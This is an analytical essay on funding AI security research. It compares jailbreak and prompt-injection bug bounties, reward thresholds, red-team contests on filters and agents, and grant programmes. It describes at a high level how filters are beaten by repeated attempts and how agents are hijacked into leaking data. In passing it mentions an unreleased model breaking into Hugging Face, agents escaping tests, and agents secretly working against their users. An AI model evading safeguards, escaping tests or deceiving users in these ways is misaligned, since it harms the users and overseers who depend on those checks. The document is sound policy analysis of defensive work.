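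Finally, the company may be able to suppress a flaw without removing it. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added a filter that blocked the reported technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Someone who gets past a patch in ordinary software has usually found something new, but someone who repeats an old jailbreak 200 times until the filter misses it may have shown only what the company already knew. A bounty's rules therefore need to specify how often an attack must get past a countermeasure to count as a new finding.

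### What the programmes buy

The table compares six programmes that pay for flaws in AI systems.

| Programme | What it pays for | Who can take part | Top reward | Confidentiality | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological threat information | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement, covering even fixed jailbreaks | Results of earlier tests |
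| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, evasion of account controls | The public | $7,500 | No non-disclosure agreement in the launch announcement | Number of rewards and recent average |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety test | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement | No totals in the July 2026 announcement |
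| Google's AI programme | Attacks that alter a victim's data, leak it or steal a model | The public | $20,000 before bonuses | Reasonable notice before publication | Payment totals |
| Microsoft's Copilot bounty | Security flaws that affect customers | The public | $30,000 | Coordinated disclosure | Company-wide totals |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Flaws in many companies' models and applications | Adults without business ties to Mozilla or the affected company | $15,000 | Until public disclosure | Index of disclosed flaws |

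The top rewards can be misleading. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers $30,000 for a critical flaw that lets an attacker run code, a familiar software problem, but at most $8,000 for a critical flaw that lets someone manipulate the model's responses. Sources differ on Google's maximum. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* gives the highest figure in the reward table, while the $30,000 in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* presumably includes bonuses.

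Each programme has many exclusions. Anthropic's excludes narrow jailbreaks, which work only for a particular question, and sends ordinary software flaws to another channel. Google's excludes jailbreaks and does not pay for a prompt injection alone, but may pay if the injection makes an assistant leak a victim's files. Microsoft's excludes offensive or inaccurate answers, attempts to reveal the model's hidden instructions, and prompt injections that affect only the attacker. It also normally excludes any category of flaw for which Microsoft is already seeking a broad countermeasure. This avoids paying for hundreds of variants, but researchers may not know which categories are excluded.

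Microsoft tells people who find a flaw in an OpenAI model to report it to OpenAI, even though OpenAI's models power some Microsoft products. OpenAI's public bounty programme does not normally pay for jailbreaks, so someone who finds one may get no payment from either company.

0DIN fills part of this gap. It accepts reports of flaws in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, and its *Program Scope* lists payments of $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak. It also excludes some flaws, such as jailbreaks that get Claude models to discuss illegal drugs. 0DIN does not need the affected developer's approval to pay. It sells a scanner and a service that warns customers about new attacks, so it has a commercial reason to buy reports of flaws that developers would rather ignore.

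A buyer cannot judge a flaw without seeing it, but once the buyer has seen it, the seller has little bargaining power. To address this, 0DIN encourages researchers to send a short summary first. Within three business days, it tells them whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what it might pay. The researcher can then decide whether to reveal the rest, though 0DIN still sets the final amount.

Of the 31 disclosures in 0DIN's published index, 29 describe flaws in more than one model, which shows why a buyer other than the developers is useful. 0DIN chooses what to buy and publish, so these disclosures may not be typical, but they fit the evidence from contests that attacks on one model often work on others.

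Private programmes can make it harder to act on such a flaw. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), a participant cannot disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. A participant who found that the same jailbreak worked on a competitor's model would need permission to warn the competitor. Anthropic could avoid this by agreeing in advance that participants may report shared flaws privately to other developers. After agreeing terms with the researcher, 0DIN tries to contact the affected company, which can then request the full report.

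### Why most public programmes exclude jailbreaks

In a review of the first year of its AI bounties, Google gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. They usually affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. Duplicates are hard to recognise. Any model may also have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible.

OpenAI has taken a similar position since its first public bounty in 2023, when it asked people to use a separate form for problems with model behaviour, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. OpenAI's current rules, quoted in *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, describe disallowed content as "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes".

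Google's first reason is the weakest, because a jailbreak may affect only one user's session and still help that user defraud other people. The rule does more to protect Google's customers from one another than to protect everyone else from them. Economists expect this kind of gap when harm to outsiders doesn't appear in a company's accounts. Google acknowledged that jailbreaks have negative effects, and it planned to fund selected researchers to study them and to work out how to judge their impact and identify duplicates.

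The other two reasons are better arguments against paying for every jailbreak than against paying for any at all. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid much of the difficulty by choosing a set of dangerous questions and paying for one technique that gets useful answers to them. Staff can then check the answers against a fixed standard, and the companies pay nothing for trivial jailbreaks, such as making the model swear, however many someone finds.

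Anthropic pays larger rewards for more detailed and accurate answers. According to the forum post, in the spring of 2026 OpenAI's programme paid the full reward only if a jailbreak cleared all five of its biosafety questions. OpenAI could choose to pay smaller amounts for partial successes, and still can. Requiring all five simplifies judging, but a technique that produces one dangerous answer out of five could still help someone do serious harm.

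The companies have a good reason to keep these programmes private, because the test questions are sensitive. Privacy also makes it practical to give researchers special access. For example, Anthropic supplies a free version of its latest model for authorised testing, with the same safeguards the public faces. But selecting people with experience means turning away some talented newcomers, who can also find jailbreaks. To include them, a company could hold an open qualifying round with harmless questions and invite the best entrants to the private programme.

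The rewards have risen quickly. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in August 2024 (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*), then $25,000 in 2025 and $35,000 by March 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and turned a temporary programme into a continuing one (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks may have become harder to find, or the companies may now expect a successful one to do more damage, but the prices alone do not show which.

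Such a programme can also cover subjects other than biology. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) contrasts this with ChatGPT's bounty, which still excluded jailbreaks. A developer could also define a test for help with large-scale fraud, but that test would be harder to write because persuasive e-mails are useful to honest businesses too.

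### How often a flaw must work

According to its launch announcement, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays for prompt injections that hijack a user's agent only if the harmful behaviour can be reproduced at least 50% of the time. The student's attack on an e-mail assistant in the earlier example worked in 12 of 40 attempts, or 30%, so it would not qualify.

A weaker attack that works 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, because the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An attacker who sends it once to each of 1,000 users can expect about 50 successes.

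The 64% figure depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose the attack always works on one account in 20, because of how those accounts are set up, and never works on the rest. Twenty attempts on one randomly chosen account would have only a 5% chance of success, while 20 attempts on different accounts would have about a 64% chance. Researchers should therefore state in their reports whether they repeated the attack on one account or tried it on several.

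Trying to jailbreak a hosted chatbot 20 times from one account may also trigger an alarm, and Anthropic uses its bounty partly to test whether its monitoring detects such attacks. A prompt injection sent to 20 different users is harder to spot, because each account receives it only once. A low success rate is therefore less reassuring for prompt injection, to which OpenAI applies its 50% rule, than for jailbreaks.

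The rule saves staff time. A reviewer needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed at least once if it works 5% of the time, compared with five attempts if it works half the time. But reviewers can misjudge whether a flaw meets a fixed threshold. If a flaw works 60% of the time and a reviewer tries it ten times, there is about a 17% chance that it will succeed fewer than five times and appear to fail the rule.

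OpenAI's detailed rules are more flexible than its announcement. The forum post notes that they allow flaws that work only some of the time if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was not "a one-off fluke". The post still considers the 50% threshold far too strict, and suggests that a single success might sometimes be enough. That standard would be too lenient for a public bounty, because staff can learn little from one success in an unknown number of attempts.

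A better rule would consider the harm as well as the frequency. For example, the company could require at least ten successes and a complete record of the attempts, and base the reward on the damage an attacker could do at that success rate. Someone with an attack that works 5% of the time would need about 200 attempts, most of which a computer could run. This would show that the flaw was real without excluding attacks that usually fail.

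### Six rewards at OpenAI

OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public on 25 March 2026. A few days later, Quinn reported in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that the program had rewarded two flaws, with an average payment of $500. By early June, according to the forum post, it had rewarded six, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum.

The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile if OpenAI paid every reward after the public launch, because two payments averaging $500 should have kept the three-month average above the minimum. The forum post dates the programme to July 2025, so OpenAI may have made the earlier payments during a private trial. If the other four rewards were $250 each, the programme had paid about $2,000 in total.

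The forum post suggested that these figures may be small because the systems are robust, researchers are scarce or the rules are read narrowly. Another possible explanation is that the 50% threshold and the exclusion of jailbreaks rule out many potential reports. OpenAI can also move a report from the safety programme to its security bounty, so some flaws involving AI may count towards the security total. The best-paid researchers may also prefer the Bio Bounty, where one success can earn $50,000.

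Judging by Google's experience, OpenAI's six rewards may not be an especially low number. In the first year of its AI bounties, Google received over 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to reduce the problem. At that rate, two months would bring about 23 reports and four useful findings, and OpenAI seems to have added four rewards between late March and early June. The companies have different products and rules, so the close match is partly luck, but that total alone does not show that OpenAI is rejecting good reports.

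The size of the payments is more unusual. Google paid over $50,000 that year, or roughly $2,100 for each report that led to a change. OpenAI's recent average for safety reports was less than an eighth of that. Low payments are common when most accepted flaws are minor, and even OpenAI's security bounty, which has a much higher maximum, averaged only $591 in the three months before Quinn's article. But the average for safety reports equalled the minimum reward, so none of the recent ones earned more than that.

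OpenAI could test these explanations by publishing how many reports it received, how many it moved elsewhere, and how many it rejected and why. If it received 20 reports in two months, too few people were looking or the rules had put them off. If it received 2,000 and rejected 500 real flaws because they worked less than half the time, the threshold would clearly be the problem. Those figures would also be more useful than the top reward to a researcher deciding where to spend a month.

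In November 2026, OpenAI announced higher rewards for its security bug bounty. Extending them to the safety programme might attract more experienced researchers, as Google's higher software rewards seem to have done. But OpenAI should first lower the programme's threshold, which requires an injection to work half the time, because someone whose injection works 30% of the time would still receive nothing.

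### Two public contests

A bounty's results usually omit the attacks that failed. Six rewards would be worrying after 50 hours of searching but might be reassuring after 50,000. A contest can record every attempt, and two large ones in 2025 gave a better idea of how much effort it took to break the systems they tested.

From 3 to 10 February, Anthropic invited the public to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what users ask a model and what it answers. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The contest had eight levels, and at each one contestants had to get a protected version of Claude to answer a different question about chemical weapons.

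Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran the other contest in March and April with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Contestants tried to make AI agents break their instructions, for example by revealing private data or carrying out a forbidden financial transaction. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, cited earlier as evidence that attacks carry over between models, reports the results.

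| | Anthropic's classifier contest | Gray Swan's agent contest |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One protected model, with eight questions | 22 agents in 44 scenarios |
| Participants | 339 | Nearly 2,000 |
| Attempts | Over 300,000 chat interactions | 1.8 million attacks |
| Successes | Four people passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak | Over 60,000 successful attacks |
| Prize money | $55,000 paid | $171,800 offered |

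Anthropic estimated that its contestants spent about 3,700 hours, so it paid about $15 an hour. Professional testers at $100 an hour would have cost $370,000. The price was low because 335 people received no money. Many of them probably took part out of curiosity or for the challenge, and might lose interest after many contests.

The result was good evidence that breaking the filters took considerable effort, but also that a determined crowd could do it in a week. In an earlier private bounty, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic changed the system before the public contest because the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power, so the two results don't show that public contests work better than private bounties.

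In May 2025 Anthropic opened another bounty on an updated, unreleased version of the classifiers. This suggests that the contest contributed to the new version, although Anthropic would probably have kept improving the classifiers anyway. The bounty also let researchers attack the new version before customers depended on it. In the same month Anthropic introduced classifiers of this kind with its model Claude Opus 4.

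About 3.3% of the attempts in Gray Swan's contest succeeded. That figure includes the many failed attempts contestants made while developing one that worked, so it is not the success rate of a typical finished attack. It also does not mean that the agents were 97% safe, because most of them broke most of the policies within 10 to 100 attempts, and someone with a computer program could make that many in an afternoon.

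Gray Swan and its partners turned a selection of the strongest attacks into a private benchmark for testing other models. The paper found little connection between a model's size or general ability and its resistance to these attacks, so developers cannot expect a more capable model to solve the problem. The paper does not establish how many of the weaknesses developers later fixed. Like any fixed set of attacks, the benchmark will need new ones to remain a fair test.

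Contests also handle some of the problems with bounties more easily. An organiser can decide in advance what counts as success and award prizes for passing a level or reaching a place on a leaderboard. It does not have to price 60,000 successful attacks separately or work out how many distinct weaknesses they represent before paying contestants. Someone still has to identify those weaknesses before the developer can repair them.

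Contests have limited coverage because contestants work on whatever earns points. A contest with eight chemistry questions does little to test whether a model will help with fraud, and contestants attacking an agent with a fixed set of tools may miss a weakness that appears when a customer connects another tool. A contestant who finds a valuable jailbreak may also save it for a programme that pays more. Organisers can reduce these problems by changing the scenarios between rounds and paying extra for new kinds of attack.

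Developers also keep changing their models after a contest ends. A short event, like the one Google held in Tokyo, can attract a lot of skilled attention to a new product. Between contests, a company needs staff or a standing bounty to test each update, and it must budget for that testing before it knows the results of the next contest.

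## Whether grants and pooled funds pay for what single companies leave undone

Bounties and contests pay for attacks that already work, so a researcher who spends a year on a new defence against prompt injection and fails gets nothing from them. Grants fund such work whether or not it succeeds, and a pooled fund can pay for research that no single company would find worth the cost. So far, though, much of the money has gone to measuring what models can do or to protecting ordinary software.

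### Paying for work that may fail

Suppose a project costs $600,000 and has a one in ten chance of producing a training method that would save each of five companies $4 million. The project is worth $400,000 on average to any one company, so none will pay for it alone. But it is worth $2 million to all five together, and if each puts $120,000 into a common fund, each can expect to get back more than three times its money.

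A prize would have to be at least $6 million for teams to break even on average, because ten teams would each spend $600,000 for every one that succeeded. Few university groups could afford the failed attempts. A grant moves that risk to the funder, who has to pay before knowing whether the idea works. Funders therefore rely on applicants' track records, which favours established groups, and many pay in instalments.

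The money also has to pay for work that would not happen without it. The UK AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* offers public grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is the right condition, but it is hard to check because every applicant has a reason to claim to meet it. A company that gives $1 million to a fund and cuts its own research by the same amount also fails to meet it, since total research funding has not increased.

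The table compares the main programmes.

| Programme | Who gives | Who selects | Terms on results | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Four AI companies and four philanthropic donors | The Meridian Institute at first, now the Frontier Model Forum | Open licences preferred, unless release would be dangerous | Research on deployed versions only |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity grants | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI may pursue the same ideas itself | Credits for OpenAI's models |
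| Open-source security grants | Five technology companies | Two bodies within the Linux Foundation | Improvements to software anyone can use | Not the main purpose |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Anthropic | Partners share lessons where they can | An unreleased model |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and philanthropists | A panel, though each funder may apply its own criteria | Set by each funder's agreement | Credits and cloud computing |
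| AI Forge (planned) | The US government | A new non-profit runs the programme | Shared among participants, preferably under open licences | Organised without the AI companies |

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the initial commitment at over $10 million, including money from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and two charitable foundations. The companies presented the fund as part of keeping their promise to the White House to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities.

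The Meridian Institute, a US non-profit that specialised in bringing together groups with conflicting interests, ran the fund with support from an advisory committee of independent experts, company experts and experienced grant-makers. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* explains that Meridian invited researchers to apply for the first round instead of holding an open competition. In November 2024, more than a year after its launch, the fund named the twelve grantees, who shared $4 million.

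That month Meridian also opened a competition for the second round. The call for cybersecurity proposals, AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), offered grants of $350,000 to $600,000 for projects lasting up to a year. It stated that the fund was independent of its funders and that critical views of them would not disqualify a proposal. Applicants had until 20 January 2025.

Meridian ran out of money before the winners were known. In May 2025 the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it would close, blaming dwindling work and a poor funding climate for US non-profits. Most of its work had nothing to do with AI, and nothing in its announcement suggests a dispute over the fund. The Frontier Model Forum took over the fund and made the second round of awards in November, ten months after the deadline. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals.

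The change made the fund less independent, at least on paper. The six members of the Forum's board work for Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The AI Safety Fund said in a notice that the Forum's closeness to developers was an advantage, because the Forum could match research to emerging safety priorities. The Forum may well choose more useful projects than an outsider would. But a researcher who wants the fund's money to study whether those six companies fix the flaws reported to them now has to ask the companies' own industry body for it.

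The best-documented results so far are two sets of test questions. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions from the non-profit SecureBio that measures whether a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use it. The firm Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, and in late 2025 the Forum was still withholding them while reviewers considered whether publication would be dangerous.

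Both sets measure what a model knows. Developers can use them to learn that a countermeasure is needed, but the sets do not supply one. Judging by their titles, at least five of the 11 second-round projects also measure what models can do or how much they help people. Two are closer to research on attacks: Faculty AI's automated red teaming for biological risks, and a study by FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, of the gap between safety measures and attackers. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch agents that secretly work against their users, which is clearly a countermeasure.

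This emphasis follows from the fund's rules. The cybersecurity call was mainly for tests of models' hacking ability, comparisons of people working with and without AI, and forecasts. A one-year limit suits a benchmark better than a new training method, which may need several attempts. The fund also restricted research to deployed models, which excluded models that companies use only internally, so a grantee could not have studied the kind of unreleased system that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

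The fund seems to have little money left. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives the fund's total as $12 million and the two rounds as $4 million and just over $5.2 million, which would leave about $2.8 million before the cost of running the fund. But the director's letter in the same report says more than $10 million has been allocated, which would leave less than $2 million. The report does not give the balance. The Forum intends to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

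Even the full $12 million, donated by eight parties over more than two years, is less than the $17.1 million Google alone paid in bug bounties in 2025.

### OpenAI's grants and payment in credits

A company that gives grants alone can move faster than a pooled fund, but it also chooses the questions. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme had funded 28 projects by March 2025, fewer than 3% of the applications it had reviewed. According to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* (2025), OpenAI then asked for proposals in five new areas, including software patching, model privacy and the security of agents. All five involve problems that affect OpenAI's own products, so the programme may fund useful defences but not work on problems that a single company has no reason to solve.

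It also introduced "microgrants", small awards of credits for using OpenAI's models. Credits are useful to a researcher who needs to test thousands of attacks, but they cannot pay a salary. If a project needs $150,000 for an engineer and $50,000 for access to a model, a $200,000 cash grant covers both, while $200,000 in credits covers only the access and leaves $150,000 that the researcher cannot use.

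Researchers who apply also risk giving away a valuable idea, because they have to reveal it before learning whether OpenAI will pay. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity grant program* asks applicants to accept that OpenAI may independently develop, fund or carry out an identical project. A company that receives a thousand proposals needs some protection, since many will resemble work it has already begun. But a grant programme could ask for a short summary first, as Mozilla's 0DIN does when researchers submit flaws.

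### Open-source software and Project Glasswing

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), which supports open-source projects, announced $12.5 million in security grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. These are five separate companies, because Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind. Two bodies within the foundation, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), manage the money.

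This is close to a textbook pooled fund, because all five companies depend on the same free software and none can keep its rivals from benefiting when someone repairs it. The donors' products also helped cause the problem the fund addresses, by making it easy to send maintainers thousands of reports. Help Net Security's *Big tech companies step in to support the open source security ecosystem* quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, as warning that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". His point was that maintainers also need help sorting the reports, which OpenSSF has the people and resources to provide.

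Anthropic committed far more in April, if its credits count at face value. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that lets selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, to find and fix flaws in important software. The partners include Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and several of Anthropic's competitors, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations, so credits made up about 96% of the total.

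The cost of the credits to Anthropic is hard to judge. If supplying a dollar's worth of use costs the company 40 cents, the $100 million in credits costs it at most $40 million. If it is short of computing power and has to turn away paying customers, the cost is closer to the full amount. Credits can also win customers. Anthropic set prices for the partners to pay once the credits ran out, and an organisation that has built its security checks around one model may not want to switch.

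Even the cash total is hard to work out. Anthropic gave $2.5 million of its $4 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, the same bodies that manage the March grants. AWS had contributed $2.5 million in March, which is what each company would give if five split the March pledge equally. Anthropic's $2.5 million may therefore be new money, or its share of the March pledge announced a second time.

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking readers to trust figures it would not explain. He also called the project "a fantastic PR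 move". Some secrecy is reasonable while flaws are unpatched, but Anthropic could still publish how many fixes independent maintainers have confirmed.

In August Anthropic announced another $35 million, the Defender Advantage Fund, to help secure open-source software. Its aims respond to the bottleneck, as grants will fund patches for known flaws in widely used projects, automation of that work that others can copy, and designs that remove whole classes of attack (The Next Web, 2026). But SecurityWeek reports that this money too consists of Claude credits. The credits can help maintainers write patches but do not pay people to check them, and 1Password's experiment suggests that checking is the harder part.

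A maintainer may find ordinary money more useful. In January 2026 Anthropic promised $1.5 million over two years to the Python Software Foundation, which supports a widely used programming language. *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation* (Willison, 2026) quotes the foundation's plan to spend some of it on security and some on its general work. The foundation had withdrawn an application for a US government grant a few months earlier, so company money can sometimes fund work that public money has not.

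Nearly all of this money is for work on flaws in conventional software. Glasswing uses an AI model to find them, but it does not pay for research into why models can be jailbroken. Counting its $100 million as research on AI vulnerabilities would greatly overstate what companies spend on that research.

### The Alignment Project and AI Forge

The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which combines public, company and philanthropic money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first 60 grants in February 2026, from a fund of over £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. Other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, AWS, and government bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia.

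The average grant is about £450,000, and the maximum was normally £1 million. Grantees can also get cloud computing, credits for using models and advice from the institute's researchers, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Only some of this research concerns attacks, but the project pays for countermeasures more directly than the AI Safety Fund does because it asks for ways to reduce risks.

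According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, shortlisted applicants worked for about four weeks with an expert who helped them improve their proposals. A panel that excluded those experts then judged the proposals, which reduces the chance that reviewers will favour a proposal they helped to write. The institute also set out its criteria in advance, including whether a proposal went beyond small improvements to existing work.

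Companies could still influence the final stage of selection, because each funder in the coalition may score applications by its own criteria and set its own grant terms. OpenAI said that its contribution would not affect how the project chose grantees, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. Publishing a list of which funder paid for which grant, with the panel's scores, would let outsiders check whether companies consistently passed over highly rated proposals on uncomfortable subjects.

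The project pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. This protects taxpayers from paying for work that never starts, but it is awkward for an independent team without savings and may discourage a project whose first six months could easily produce nothing.

Publicly led funding has not been steady either. In February the government said a second round would open in the summer. By August the institute had closed applications and thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Doctoral students and small laboratories would struggle to plan five years of work around a fund that may run only once.

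The United States plans a research programme with no role for AI companies. Granted AI, a website that tracks grants, reports that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Science Foundation launched the programme, AI Forge, in June 2026. Only US universities and military academies can take part. A new non-profit would run it and fund projects of about $750,000 to $3 million each in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), methods of controlling AI systems, and resistance to attack. Participants would share their intellectual property, preferably under open licences.

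Research on attacks is one of AI Forge's three subjects, and it offers larger grants than the AI Safety Fund. In June the agencies were still asking universities for information, so AI Forge shows what the government wants to buy but not what the money will achieve. The projects would last only a year. Unless a developer agreed to give them more access, universities would have to work with open-weight models or public products and could not run some of the most important tests.

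### What two older consortia achieved

Other industries have pooled research funding for decades. The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, studies how air pollution harms people. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle and engine makers have each provided about half of its core funding. The two sides distrusted each other's research, and each needed results the other would accept.

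A research committee, rather than either side, selects and oversees the studies. A separate review committee, which has no part in the selection, publishes a commentary on the finished work. The institute publishes results whether or not they suit its sponsors.

A dispute in the 1990s tested this arrangement. Two large American studies had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, and the agency relied on them when it set stricter limits in 1997. Industry groups wanted the underlying data, which included confidential information about participants. Harvard University, whose researchers had run one of the studies, asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis. In 2000 the reanalysis team, led by Daniel Krewski, largely confirmed the original findings. The institute published this result, although the diesel engine makers that helped fund it had little reason to welcome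 it. The large amount of money at stake makes this stronger evidence of independence, but one case cannot prove that such a body will always resist its sponsors.

Fourteen US chipmakers founded SEMATECH in 1987 for a different purpose, to improve manufacturing when they were losing ground to Japanese competitors. DARPA, which now backs AI Forge, contributed about $100 million a year. Members paid 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

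SEMATECH's members first planned to develop production methods together, but they were reluctant to share the knowledge that gave each of them an advantage. SEMATECH then concentrated on the equipment suppliers they shared. Better equipment helped every member without requiring them to reveal much. Some members disliked the change and left, and smaller chipmakers complained that the minimum fee kept them out.

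The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared members with other US chipmakers and estimated in 1996 that SEMATECH had reduced its members' own research spending by about 9%, or roughly $300 million. They took this as a sign that members had stopped duplicating one another's work. That is a benefit, but it weakens the argument for the subsidy, because companies that save money by cooperating should be willing to pay for the cooperation themselves. SEMATECH gave up federal funding after 1996 and continued without it. American chipmakers recovered in those years, but a trade agreement with Japan, competition from South Korea and the growth of the market for processors also helped them, so the recovery alone is weak evidence of SEMATECH's effect.

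Each consortium suits a different part of AI security. Tests whose results a developer's critics and customers must trust need a body like the Health Effects Institute, with a public funder to balance the companies and separate people to choose and review the work. The Alignment Project is closer to this model than the AI Safety Fund, which has no government funder and, since Meridian closed, no manager from outside the industry.

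Shared countermeasures are more like SEMATECH's equipment. Developers may refuse to pool their training methods, which give one model an advantage over another, but they have less to lose by jointly paying for secure test environments, tools that limit an agent's permissions, or public collections of new attacks. Given the SEMATECH evidence, a fall in companies' own spending after they join a fund could mean either that they have stopped duplicating each other's work or that they are using the fund as an excuse to do less. Finding out which would require comparing the work itself.

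### Free riders, competition law and awkward subjects

A company has the same reason to avoid paying into a common fund as to wait for a rival's free defence, since it can use the results without paying. Amazon and Meta have seats on the Frontier Model Forum's board, but the Forum does not list them among the AI Safety Fund's supporters. Their safety teams can still use the virology test that the fund paid for. They may be contributing in other ways, such as by supporting the Forum, which now has to manage the fund. Developers outside the Forum contribute nothing to it and can use whatever it publishes.

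SEMATECH's fee shows one way to limit this, because members could not choose how much to pay and still keep their seats. Linking the fee to sales also means that small companies pay less, provided the minimum is low. But only companies that join have to pay the fee, whereas a levy would apply to everyone.

In March 2025 the Forum's members also agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, including jailbreaks and poisoned data. This gives developers a reason to join, and it could let competitors warn each other much faster than they could through research grants. But the annual report does not give the number of warnings exchanged, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence in 2026 that developers were passing reports on. The agreement also leaves out companies that are not members, so a small company with the same flaw as a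 member may not be warned.

Competition law limits what companies can agree, though it leaves room for joint research. In the United States, the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires courts to weigh the benefits of such research against any harm to competition. A venture that has registered with the government also pays only actual damages if it loses a case, instead of three times that amount. A fund that gives grants to universities should therefore be fairly safe. An agreement between developers to hold back new models until a shared defence is ready would be much riskier, because it would restrict what customers can buy. If the public needs all developers to wait, a legislature can require the delay instead.

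A fund can also discourage research on subjects that are awkward for its donors without rejecting any critical proposals, because its managers write the call and researchers write proposals to fit it. Judging by their titles, none of the projects in the AI Safety Fund's second round studies how quickly its donors fix reported flaws, whether their safe harbours work, or how often their internal agents escape from tests. Perhaps nobody proposed such a study. Researchers who want a year's funding, and may later want access to an unreleased model, have good reason not to propose one. Several grantees also work with the donors in other ways. Apollo now has staff inside OpenAI, and SecureBio has reviewed part of a risk report for Anthropic.

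A fund could set aside part of its budget, perhaps a fifth, for studies of its donors' own conduct, and let people with no ties to the companies choose the studies. Donors would have to hand over the relevant records to be members, because funding alone would not give researchers access to them.
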